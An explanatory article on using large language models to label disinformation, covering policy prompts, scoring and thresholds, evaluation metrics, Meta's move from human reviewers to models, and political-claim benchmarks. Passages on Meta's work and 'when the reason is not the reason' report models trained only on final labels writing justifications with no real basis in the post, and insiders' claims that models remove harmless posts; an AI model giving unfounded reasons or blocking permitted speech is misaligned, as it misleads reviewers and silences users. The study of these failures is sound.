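# Using large language models to label disinformation: what automated moderation can and cannot be trusted to do

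## What is a disinformation label, and how does a language model produce one?

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform will show, mark, push down or remove. Platforms began with keyword filters and human reviewers. Since about 2016, as Bernard notes in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), they have also used machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories. They are now giving a growing share of the work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The platform gives the model a written rule and a post, and the model returns a label, which is a category such as "false", "propaganda" or "acceptable". Readers see either nothing or a reader notice, a line of text that the platform attaches to the post.

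Some of these posts are political, and they are hard to categorize even without a model, because people use "disinformation" to mean several different things.

### Four questions about one post

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who posts it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Propaganda is organised communication meant to advance a political cause, and it may be true, false or mixed. Political persuasion is any attempt to change political views or votes. Most of it is legitimate, including ordinary election campaigning.

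A hypothetical post from the week before a city election reads, "The mayor shut nine polling stations on the east side. Vote her out on Tuesday." If the mayor did shut nine and an angry resident wrote the post, it is only political persuasion. If the city closed two stations and moved seven to new addresses, and the resident misread the list, the same words are misinformation. They are disinformation if the writer works for the rival candidate, has the correct list and posts "nine" anyway. If the mayor did shut nine, but the rival's office sends the message to 300 volunteers to post as if each had thought of it, it is propaganda even though it is true.

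In another variant, the mayor closed nine stations but opened eleven larger ones nearby. The post gives the right number but leaves readers with the wrong idea, so it is misleading and counts as misinformation. Many people, probably the mayor's opponents most of all, would dispute that label.

The categories overlap. All disinformation is also misinformation, and a knowingly false post from an organised campaign belongs in all four categories. It is easier to keep four questions apart. The first is whether the post is false or misleading, which the city's records can settle. The second is whether the writer intends to deceive, which depends on what the writer knew. The third is whether someone is organising it, and the evidence for that is in other accounts and how they coordinate. The fourth is whether the post is manipulative, meaning that it works by getting around the reader's judgement,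 with invented urgency or a made-up threat. The wording helps most with this last question because loaded language is visible in the post, but a post can also manipulate by leaving something out, and nobody can spot the omission without knowing the facts.

The post's fifteen words are identical in every version above, so no person or machine could tell the versions apart from the text alone. A model that receives only the text and must choose "disinformation" or "not disinformation" has to guess the poster's state of mind. A platform that wants a model to label disinformation therefore has to supply more than the text, or write a rule that replaces intent with something observable, such as whether the claim contradicts the election office's published list.

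### Labels for AI-generated content

Platforms also attach "AI labels" to posts. These are reader notices in the vocabulary above, but they concern how someone made the picture, video or sound, rather than whether the post is disinformation.

Meta and X were both expanding their AI labels in late 2026. On 2 December, Facebook announced that it would keep realistic AI-generated content out of recommendations when Meta detects the AI and the creator has not disclosed it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). The creator can then disclose it, or ask for a review if Meta has made a mistake. Repeated failures to disclose bring restrictions on the whole profile or Page. Content that carries the notice stays up. The rule exempts material that is obviously unreal or only lightly edited (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). It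 covers still images as well as video and sound, whereas an undated Meta help page says images need no such notice. X was testing automated notices that explain how AI contributed to a post and why the system flagged it, which gives creators something specific to dispute (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*).

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes two European laws that also promote the labelling of AI-generated content. Since August 2026 the AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output, and it requires those who use such systems professionally to disclose deepfakes. The Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures that the largest platforms can take against risks to elections and public debate. The AI Act defines a deepfake as material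 that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The test is whether viewers would take the material for the real thing, regardless of whether its caption is accurate.

Detection also works differently. A platform can search a file for metadata or an invisible watermark left by the generator, but false claims carry no such marks. However, when Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded the output of ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, they found that the platforms commonly stripped the marks. Most of the deepfakes that their experts identified in posts on high-risk subjects carried no notice from the platform, so a missing notice is poor evidence that a video is genuine.

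A campaign could therefore receive an AI notice for illustrating the true version of the post with an AI-generated photograph of a locked door, while a staffer who types the false version by hand would receive none.

Readers seem to take information about a post's origin as a hint about whether it is true. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) distinguish notices about process (how someone made the content) from notices about harm (whether it may mislead). In two survey experiments, they showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a notice. In the first experiment, a notice that mentioned only the use of AI lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and one that called the image manipulated lowered it by 0.27. Every image in these experiments was misleading, so the doubt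 was justified, but the same hint would mislead readers about a true post. Earlier research they cite found that an "AI-generated" tag made people doubt true and false headlines alike.

### From written policy to action

The labelling process itself is fairly simple to write down. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a team at Meta, express it as a formula. The prompt, which is the text that goes into the model, joins three parts:

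prompt = instruction + policy + content

The model uses the prompt to estimate the probability that the content breaks the policy, P(violation | prompt). The formula applies to any rule, and one of the team's examples is about whether two profile pictures match.

The **policy** for the election post might read, "A post violates this rule if it makes a false statement about where, when or how people can vote." The sample prompt from Liu and colleagues breaks the policy into yes-or-no questions and ends with a conclusion. Here the questions could be whether the post makes a factual claim about voting arrangements, and whether that claim contradicts the election office's list.

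The same sample prompt includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. A biography that mentions a job with the rival campaign is evidence about who is speaking, but none of these details shows what the writer believed.

**Retrieval** is an optional step in which software searches for relevant documents, in this case the city's current list of polling stations, and adds them to the prompt. Without it, the model has only what it learned in training, which probably ended before the mayor closed any polling stations. Bernard describes a system at Google that uses retrieval to vet social media posts before they appear in a panel of search results. The prompt also includes clear examples of acceptable and unacceptable posts, and people check the output and feed corrections back.

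**Label, score and reason.** The model usually writes out its reasoning and then the label. The score is the probability the model assigns to the word for "violation" when it produces the label. By then the reasoning has normally reached a conclusion, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. A score of 0.99 may mean only that the label follows from the reasoning, which could be wrong.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first is to run the model several times on the same post, with fresh reasoning each time, and average the scores. If three runs on the election post give 0.98 and a fourth gives 0.04, the average is 0.745, which reflects uncertainty that no single score shows. The second is to have the model make an initial decision, answer narrower questions about the evidence, and then decide again, with the score taken from the last decision. Both are meant to improve calibration,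 so that posts scored 0.8 violate the rule about 80% of the time.

The reason a model writes for its label is weak evidence of how it arrived at that label. When the team trained a model with rewards only for correct final labels, its explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and it increasingly wrote justifications that fitted the expected label but had no real basis in the post. Adding rewards for the length and quality of the reasoning improved the explanations. A reviewer can still use a reason by checking it against the policy and the post.

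The system treats a post as violating when its score reaches a chosen threshold. The election post scored 0.745, so it counts as a violation if the threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.8. Engineers choose the threshold by testing different values on posts that people have already judged. The choice depends on whether the platform would rather flag some acceptable posts or miss some violations.

The platform chooses what to do with a labelled post. It can add a reader notice, rank the post lower, remove it or refer it to a person. It can also set a different threshold for each action, such as 0.7 for a notice and 0.95 for removal. The model's output doesn't determine these choices. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces a downloadable model built for this kind of labelling, leaves developers to decide how, if at all, to use the model's conclusions.

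In practice, another stage often comes before these. Reasoning models are too slow and expensive to run on every post, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers in its own systems to choose what the reasoning model examines. The reasoning model never checks the content they miss against the written policy.

### Measuring the labels

Choosing a threshold, or checking whether the system works at all, requires reference labels, which are human judgements of the same posts under the same policy. Good reference labels take a lot of work to produce. Liu and colleagues report that at Meta, policy makers first label a few hundred representative examples. Policy teams then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which go through several rounds of correction. Reviewers also disagree with one another. An accuracy figure therefore measures agreement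 with particular people applying a particular rule, and the choice of people matters when the rule concerns a contested political claim.

Imagine 100 posts. According to the reference labels, 20 violate the rule and 80 are acceptable. The model flags 24.

| | Reference label: violating | Reference label: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the post | 16 | 8 (false positives) | 24 |
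| Model leaves the post alone | 4 (false negatives) | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that really violate the rule: 16 of 24, or 67%.
- **Recall** is the share of violating posts that the model flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of acceptable posts that the model leaves alone: 72 of 80, or 90%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73. The harmonic mean stays low if either figure is low, so a model cannot earn a good F1 by flagging everything.

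Researchers often report "macro F1", which averages the F1 of each category with equal weight. If "acceptable" is treated as a category, its F1 here is 0.92 and the macro F1 is about 0.83, which makes the same decisions look much better than an F1 of 0.73 does. Plain accuracy makes them look better still. The model agrees with the reference label on 88 of the 100 posts, but a model that flagged nothing would agree on 80.

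Raising the threshold reduces the number of acceptable posts wrongly flagged but increases the number of violating posts missed. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 12 posts, 11 of them violating. The platform now wrongly flags one acceptable post instead of eight, but misses nine violating posts instead of four. Precision rises to 92% and recall falls to 55%. Which setting is better depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. High precision matters more if it removes them than if it sends them to a reviewer. In practice, precision would usually be lower than in this example, because violating posts are usually far rarer than one in five, and precision falls as that share (the base rate) falls.

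### What changes when the policy is a prompt

To build an older classifier, human annotators first apply the platform's guidelines to thousands of posts. Training then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its output matches the annotators' labels. As OpenAI points out, such a classifier never receives the policy itself. It learns whatever distinguishes the posts that people marked as violating from the rest. If the platform changes the rule, people have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain the classifier.

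In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025) named the newer method, in which the policy goes into the prompt and a general-purpose model applies it directly. They also note an advantage of the old method, which is that across thousands of examples, the other annotators' labels tend to outweigh one annotator's misreading. A prompt has no such safeguard, so its text has to include everything the platform means.

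People's judgements are still part of the process, so the contrast is less sharp than it seems. OpenAI trained the internal predecessor of its model by rewarding it for matching expert decisions, and the Meta team trained its models on expert labels while keeping the policy in the prompt. People also need reference labels to tell whether a prompt works as its writer intended.

Policy teams can now revise policies faster. Dave Willner, a former Facebook executive who now sells moderation models to platforms, told a 2025 conference at Stanford that teams can test a change immediately, whereas retraining classifiers or outsourced moderators took months. Bernard quotes him describing the old way as "like designing airplanes without a wind tunnel". Although Willner has a commercial interest in the comparison, the mechanism he describes is real.

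If someone changes "a false statement" in the voting rule to "a false or misleading statement", the version of the post in which the mayor closed nine stations and opened eleven becomes a violation, as do many other campaign posts that cite a correct number and leave out the context. Making a change of that size now takes a two-word edit. Under the older method, it would have meant briefing annotators and relabelling examples, and many people would have noticed it.

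Edits to a policy that don't alter its meaning can also change the labels a model gives. Palla and colleagues tested this on 2,115 playlist requests that users had typed into a music service and moderators had sorted into categories such as hate and self-harm. They varied the policy text's punctuation, length and file format, and tried bullet points. Two of the rewritten prompts had almost the same overall accuracy but labeled some of the same requests differently, which shows that a stable average can hide changes in individual decisions. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small one from 2024, and playlist requests are very different from election posts, so the experiment provides little evidence about how large the effect is in current systems.

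Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, add that the platform's prompt is rarely the only set of instructions the model has. The model's developer has its own, which take priority where the two conflict and can override even a sentence in the prompt that looks like a hard rule. They also doubt that platforms can revise their prompts as quickly as the technique seems to allow, since a careful platform still has to draft, evaluate and try out new wording before relying on it.

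If a label is wrong, the fault may lie in the policy's wording, the model's handling of it, or both. The policy writer, the engineer who edited the prompt and the model's supplier can each blame the others. Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a version history for prompts that records each change and the reason for it, as programmers do for code.

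## Why hand this work to language models, and why not?

The fullest public record of a platform moving moderation from people to language models comes from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Even there, outsiders know little about how well the models handle political content.

### Meta's move from reviewers to models

For years Meta has used AI to find spam and abuse, while firms such as Accenture supplied people to review posts. WYSU (2025), a public radio station, reported that by May 2025 the company was relying more on AI to enforce its rules. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced a much larger change. Over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps, wherever they consistently did better than its current methods, and would use fewer outside contractors. The new tools are based on large language models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta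 to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to compare each model with its most experienced reviewers before letting it act. People would still write the policies, and would make the final decision on appeals of disabled accounts.

The results in the announcement are strong but narrow. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no review team had caught. Another caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports of impersonation fell by more than 80% for the most imitated celebrities. Meta published no result on political claims, and success with scams is weak evidence that the systems can judge them. In one of the company's examples, a system recognised a fake shop by its combination of a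 sporting goods store's real logo, a suspicious web address and unusually low prices. The store can confirm that the site is not its own, but nobody can settle a post's claim that a mayor abandoned the east side in the same way.

According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the Financial Times reported in June that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that would once have gone to people, and that Meta was aiming for 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the same report, dates the halfway mark to 2025, before the March announcement. Insiders complained that the models blocked or hid harmless posts and that the company had too few ways to measure their performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

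The Guardian published similar complaints on 25 November. Employees described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and systems that miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that break no rule. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one employee from the Guardian's account as saying that even people with a contact inside Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help. The job cuts are not in doubt. Meta cut some 8,000 jobs in the spring, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). The cuts included staff on the integrity teams, which deal with hate speech and coordinated disinformation, as the digital rights network APC notes in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

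Meta told the Guardian in November that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more real violations. The Financial Times had already reported both figures in June, so the statement added no evidence. It also gave no breakdown by subject or language, and systems that make fewer mistakes on average can still make more on a particular subject. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 20 of them on political posts. Models that make 13% fewer will make 870, but 60 of those could be on political posts, three times as many as the humans made.

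The employees' accounts have the opposite weakness. Staff hear about the cases that go badly wrong, and some may fear for their own jobs, so their accounts can't be used to estimate an error rate. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) includes a count with a similar problem. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, but some of that rise could be because more people knew where to report a takedown. Meta and its employees could both be right if the models do better on most posts, which are routine, but worse on difficult ones, and fewer people are left to correct those mistakes.

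Several of the most visible failures in autumn 2026 were political, although it is not clear that a language model caused any of them. In late September Meta briefly stopped the campaign page of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, from running political ads. On the same day it took down an Instagram profile that had just published a viral video about Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It later reversed both decisions (Martins, *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions*, 2026). In October the American protest coalition No Kings lost its Instagram account for several hours during rallies that promoted early voting. A Florida Senate candidate also ran into restrictions, and Meta blamed errors in its systems each time (Wallace, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, 2026). The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation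 decisions, criticised the company over the No Kings and Brazilian cases (Combs, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, 2026).

In the No Kings case, Meta's spokesman blamed a system that detects unusually frequent posting, according to NefoGO's *Meta Apologizes After Automated Error Suspends Voting Rights Protest Group on Instagram*. Such a system counts actions without interpreting posts. Although the episode is good evidence that automation can silence a political group at a critical moment, we can learn little from it about how language models judge political speech.

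### Which misinformation rules still apply, and where

How much political judgment a model's task involves depends on the rules it enforces, and Meta's rules now differ by country. In January 2025 the company announced that it was ending its American partnerships with fact-checkers, independent organisations that rate the accuracy of viral posts. It replaced them with Community Notes, which users write on posts. A note appears only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

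Meta's *Misinformation* lists the rules for removal, which are the same everywhere. Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* and *Community Notes* explain how the rest depends on location.

| | United States | 16 Latin American countries | Other countries with fact-checking partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of false claims that risk imminent physical harm or interfere with voting or a census | Yes | Yes | Yes |
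| Reader notice based on a fact-checker's rating | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lower ranking after a fact-checker's "false" rating | No | Yes | Yes |
| Community Notes | Visible to readers | In testing, not yet visible | No |

Meta began the test in September 2026 in the sixteen countries, which run from Mexico to Argentina but do not include Brazil. It gave no date for a full launch, when the notes would start to replace fact-checking. In every country, Meta may also attach a notice for readers to realistic AI-generated or altered media that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter. The rule for advertisers is stricter, since the advertising version of Meta's *Misinformation* policy bars ads that contain anything fact-checkers have debunked.

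The voting rule covers false claims about when, where and how people can vote, who is eligible, whether a vote will count and whether a candidate is running. The false version of the post about nine closed polling stations would probably break this rule in any country. A false post that the same mayor took a bribe from a property developer would not, because it doesn't prevent anyone from voting. In the United States, the bribery post keeps its full reach even if it receives a Community Note. In countries with fact-checkers, a fact-checker can rate the post false, and Meta then adds a notice and may rank it lower.

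Software already plays a part in that second route. When Meta's systems predict that a post is misinformation, they send it to fact-checkers and may show it to fewer people before anyone has reviewed it, according to Meta's undated page *Fact-Checked Misinformation*. A true post can therefore lose readers because of a prediction that a fact-checker later rejects.

Meta thus acts on fewer political claims in the United States than it used to, while automating more of its enforcement. Under its American rules, a language model has fairly little to decide about political truth, mainly whether a post misstates how an election works. A platform that wanted to label political falsehoods in general would need the model to do much more.

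### The practical arguments

The most obvious argument for using language models is the volume of posts. Meta's policy page lists over 15,000 reviewers, though that figure may predate this year's cuts. If 15,000 people each judged one post a minute for eight hours a day, they would review 7.2 million posts a day and need more than four months to review a billion. The Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) agree in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that human review alone cannot reach the scale required.

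Fact-checkers can investigate a spreading claim once, and software can then copy their verdict to the many posts that repeat it. A group quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* compared about 35 million fact-checking notices in the European Union with roughly 900 visible Community Notes in the American test, over a similar period. The comparison is harsh on Community Notes, which was just starting, but it does show how much copying takes place. Meta has a little over 90 fact-checking partners worldwide, and they can't have investigated 35 million claims, so nearly all of those notices must be copies. Recognising that a reworded post makes the same claim is a much smaller task than deciding whether the claim is true, and a language model may be well suited to it.

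Speed is a better argument for using a model, at least close to an election. The same group complained that Community Notes often take days to appear. A notice about a false polling address is useless after the vote, and a model with the official list could respond within seconds. It could also remove a correct post just as quickly. Meta restored the No Kings account the same day, but the organisers had already lost several hours of a one-day event. Fast action therefore makes most sense when authoritative information already exists before the post appears, as it usually does for polling stations. In the first hour after an explosion or a disputed count, the model may have nothing reliable to retrieve.

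Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered around 80 languages. This could be the largest gain of all, because even a mediocre model may improve moderation for people whose language Meta didn't cover before. But Meta's staff told the Guardian that the systems are weakest outside English, and the company's announcement doesn't include error rates by language. If a platform lets a model remove posts in a language it handles badly, and employs nobody who can read the appeals, speakers of that language could be worse off than with no moderation.

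Meta also argues that AI helps it apply human judgement "more consistently across billions of pieces of content". Consistency is valuable because two people who write the same thing should get the same treatment, but it also changes the pattern of mistakes. If 5% of human reviewers mistake a harmless slang phrase for a threat, most people who use it keep their posts, but if the platform's only model makes that mistake, they could all lose them. Those losses would fall on the particular regions and groups that use the slang. Engineers can, however, find the model's mistake and correct it once, which is much harder with a habit spread among thousands of reviewers. The model also stays consistent only while the prompt's exact wording stays the same, as the Spotify experiment showed.

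Aswad and colleagues hope that language models will bring better explanations of moderation decisions, among other benefits. Current explanations are poor. When Meta restricted Lula's campaign page, it said that "some of its activities don't follow our rules" without naming either the activities or the rules. A company could use a language model to name the rule and quote the offending sentence for every decision at little extra cost, but a company that restricts a page under a particular rule can presumably name the rule without one. Useful explanations depend at least as much on what the company is willing to disclose.

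The most sympathetic argument for automation is that it could protect human moderators, who look at violence and abuse all day, often for low pay. Meta wants AI to take over the repetitive review of graphic content. Automation doesn't entirely remove the harm, because models learn from examples that people have labelled. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) cites a Time investigation which found that Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme material for an earlier ChatGPT model. Workers don't necessarily benefit when the job goes away, either. Meta ended a large contract in February 2026 and left more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work. A model that screens graphic videos could still spare many people a great deal of distress, but this gives little reason to automate judgements about political claims, because reading about polling stations and tax rates is rarely traumatic.

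The Financial Times also reported that the change would save Meta billions of dollars and help pay for its investments in AI, though Meta denies that this is the motive. The motive doesn't affect how accurate the models are, but it does affect how the savings are used. A company could spend part of them on specialists for difficult cases and appeals, and Meta says it plans to strengthen its specialised internal team. The employees' accounts suggest that so far the specialists have been leaving too.

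### Who decides what is false?

Even a model that made very few mistakes would face objections of principle, including one in Meta's misinformation policy. A rule against graphic violence specifies what it prohibits, so people who disagree with it can still follow it. But nobody can write a complete list of false claims, because facts change and people know different things. Meta also concedes that it lacks "perfect access to information", and for these reasons it considers a general ban on misinformation unenforceable.

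Disinformation is also harder to label when the politics are contested. In the version of the polling post where the mayor closed nine stations and opened eleven larger ones, the city's records are complete and public. People would still disagree about whether the post misleads, because they disagree about which facts a fair account has to include. A more capable model would not resolve this, because there is no referee whom both sides accept.

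However, many political falsehoods are simpler than that, such as a wrong election date or polling station address. Meta's removal rules rely on outside authorities for such facts. For claims that risk violence, the rules define misinformation as something that "an authoritative third party" has found to be false, and some claims about conditions at American polling places need a ruling from an election authority. A model that enforces these rules has to recognise when a post contradicts somebody else's finding, but it doesn't have to decide what is true. The person who wrote the post can dispute either the finding or the model's judgement that the post contradicts it.

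That answer works only as long as people have reason to trust the authority. A partisan can run an election office, and a health agency can reverse its advice after a change of government. Meta's vaccine rule depends on what public health authorities conclude, so a platform that fully automated it could apply a politically motivated reversal to every post on the subject within hours. Human reviewers with the same instructions would also apply the reversal, but more slowly.

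The lack of a neutral authority is therefore an objection to any central labelling of contested claims, whether people or models do it. The objection matters more with language models because they make it practical to label many more claims. Fact-checkers have limited time and spend it on claims that are spreading widely. A model could just as easily label a remark that a retired teacher makes to forty friends, and many people who accept fact-checks of senators would not accept that.

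### Power over speech

Aswad and colleagues also worry about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms". A few companies make the most capable models, and platforms may come to depend on them. Meta used Google's Gemini for moderation before telling employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to the Financial Times report. If several platforms use the same model, a post it misclassifies may disappear from all of them, and the author can't simply post it elsewhere. An earlier Oversight Board paper, *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, warned that such systems can "lean to one side of ideological divides". That bias would affect moderation across an entire platform, whereas one moderator's bias affects only the posts they review.

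A few people already held power over moderation long before language models did the reviewing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended the company's fact-checking across the United States with one announcement. Outsiders can also test a model more easily than a workforce, by giving it thousands of pairs of posts that differ only in the party they mention. In practice, they need either the platform's cooperation or a downloadable model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Downloadable models also let a small platform apply its own rules, although everyone who uses one also gets any leaning its developer trained into it.

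A large workforce has one safeguard that a model lacks, because many people see what the company does and can report it. During the Brazilian campaign, Meta employees acknowledged in internal messages that restrictions had hindered Lula's accounts. Those messages became public, as EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) notes, though Meta denied favouring either side. If a company told 15,000 reviewers to treat one party leniently, somebody would very probably object or tell a journalist. Putting the same instruction in a prompt might require only three or four people to agree.

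Governments have reason to take an interest in those three or four people. Before the 2024 election, Donald Trump wrote that if Zuckerberg did anything illegal "he will spend the rest of his life in prison", a threat quoted in Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. Days before Trump's second term began, Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's fact-checking in the United States. Platformer called this a surrender, while Zuckerberg presented it as a return to free expression. The timing doesn't prove which of them is right, but it does show that political pressure needn't be a demand to censor, since a government may equally want fewer notices on its supporters' posts.

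Such pressure works better when the rule is in a prompt, because the company can give in with a small edit that few people notice. Meta's public misinformation policy has a dated change log, which is a useful protection, but a log of the public rule would not reveal a change to the prompt used to apply it.

A government could also run such a system itself. The same downloadable model that compares posts with a list of polling stations can also apply a policy that reads, "A post violates this rule if it insults the president." Developers can train a model to refuse some instructions, but a state with capable engineers could retrain it or build its own. This danger is a weak argument against platforms using language models, since a censor would have the technology whether or not Facebook used it. It is a stronger argument for limiting what governments can demand of platforms and for keeping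 records of those demands.

### When the reason is not the reason

Liu and colleagues found that a model can justify a label with a reason that has no real basis in the post. This matters more in politics than with spam. A candidate who loses an account wants to know why, and a fluent paragraph about "misleading electoral content" could hide that the model reacted to a party's name or a dialect.

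People also invent reasons after the fact, and nobody can inspect a reviewer's thinking to check, so we usually judge human decisions by whether the stated reason holds up. Anyone can verify a reason such as "The post gives Oak Street as a polling station, and the election office's list of 3 November does not include it" without knowing how the model produced it. "The post uses manipulative framing" offers nothing to verify. A platform could reasonably require a checkable reason before it acts on a label, which would rule out automatic action on many of the political posts that people argue about most.

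Checking the model's reason in one case doesn't show whether it applies that reason evenly. It might flag the wrong address in one party's posts and miss the same mistake in the other's, and every reason it gave would still be true. Detecting this requires comparing its labels across many posts.

Platforms can also use automation as an excuse instead of explaining their decisions. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, argues that platforms increasingly describe restrictions on political accounts as "technical incidents" and so avoid responsibility for how they design their products. Some Meta employees similarly suggested to the Guardian that opaque AI systems can obscure contentious decisions. Neither has shown that Meta used an error as cover for a deliberate choice. But a company that blames a system error explains very little unless it also discloses which system was involved, what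 rule it was applying and who had approved its use.

### Comparing models with the alternatives

Human moderation has many of these faults too. APC, which opposes Meta's cuts, describes a history of chronic understaffing, inconsistent enforcement and slow responses to appeals, above all in countries with little influence over the company. It fears the cuts will make all of this worse. A fair test of a model would compare it with the human review that people in a given country actually received, which varies enormously. Portuguese speakers in São Paulo may be losing competent reviewers that speakers of small languages may never have had.

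Leaving a false post without a notice is also a choice, because the platform still decides how prominently to show it, and readers who see no notice may assume that nobody has found a problem. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examined Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. It found that 3.0% of them carried a Community Note, compared with 20.5% on X. Among the posts without one was a false claim of voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta answered that it now attaches notes to twice as many American posts a day as it did fact-checking notices, and that its system is newer than X's. Meta could be attaching more notices overall while missing most of the posts AFP checked, because users can write many notes about things that fact-checkers don't cover. Notes also need agreement between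 people who usually disagree, which is hardest to get on the most divisive claims.

None of this shows that a model should fill the gap. Fact-checkers could fill some of it, and The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the Oversight Board wants Meta to keep them alongside the notes. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* quotes AFP's news director, Phil Chetwynd, who argues that the two systems belong together because people who write notes need reliable reporting to cite. AFP has a financial interest as one of Meta's paid partners, but note writers do depend on that reporting. So do language models that search for evidence about a new political claim, because they can find only what someone has already investigated and published.

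## How well do language models judge whether a political claim is true?

A language model can be very good at recognising a claim that fact-checkers have already rated but poor at judging one that nobody has examined. Accuracy figures often combine the two, so the table separates four tasks. It shows how each applies to the post about nine closed polling stations and gives a grade for the evidence from tests published between June 2025 and November 2026.

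| Task | Applied to the polling post | Evidence that models do it well |
|---|---|---|
| Finding checkable claims | Notice that "shut nine polling stations" is a factual claim and "Vote her out" is not | Thin, because recent tests start from a claim that someone has already chosen |
| Matching known claims | Recognise that the post repeats a claim that a fact-checker rated last week | Strong when the wording is close |
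| Judging new claims with evidence | Compare the post with the city's records before any fact-checker has written about it | Mixed, and only as good as the documents |
| Judging breaking news | Decide within an hour of the announcement, while records are missing or out of date | Weak |

### Finding claims to check

Researchers have long treated claim-finding as a separate task. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), Shah notes that the CheckThat! Lab, a series of shared tests for automated fact-checking, separates it from matching and verification. If a person reads the results, a false alarm does little harm because a fact-checker can skip it. Missing a claim is worse because nobody then looks at it.

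People also want different claims checked from those that fact-checkers choose. Wack and Warren (2026) calculated in *Fact-check?* that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". They also collected questions that users of X put to Grok, the platform's chatbot, in January and February 2026. Among the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. Some of Grok's verdicts are surely wrong, but the difference is large. Many tests of language models use fact-checkers' archives. A model inclined to answer "false" will look accurate on these tests but would make far more errors on the posts that ordinary readers ask about.

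### Answering from memory

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates claims on a six-label scale: "True", "Mostly true", "Half true", "Mostly false", "False" and "Pants on fire". DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and October 2024. The prompt contained the claim and the name of whoever made it, and the model had to choose one of the six labels or answer "Not enough information".

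The team also tested models with web search, reasoning models (which work through a problem before they answer) and models that received summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. These are the macro F1 scores for some of the models, which date from July 2024 to March 2025:

| Model | No documents | Own web search | Six summaries of fact-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
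| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |

Without documents, the standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32, while picking labels at random would score about 0.16. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact on 27% of the claims. Answering "False" every time would have matched it on 31%, although the comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o because it could also decline to answer.

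Most of these claims were years old, and PolitiFact's articles about them are free to read online, so the models' training data probably included many of the verdicts, but the models had evidently not memorised them. Reasoning helped little, since it can't supply facts a model doesn't have. OpenAI's o1 had the best score without documents, but the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

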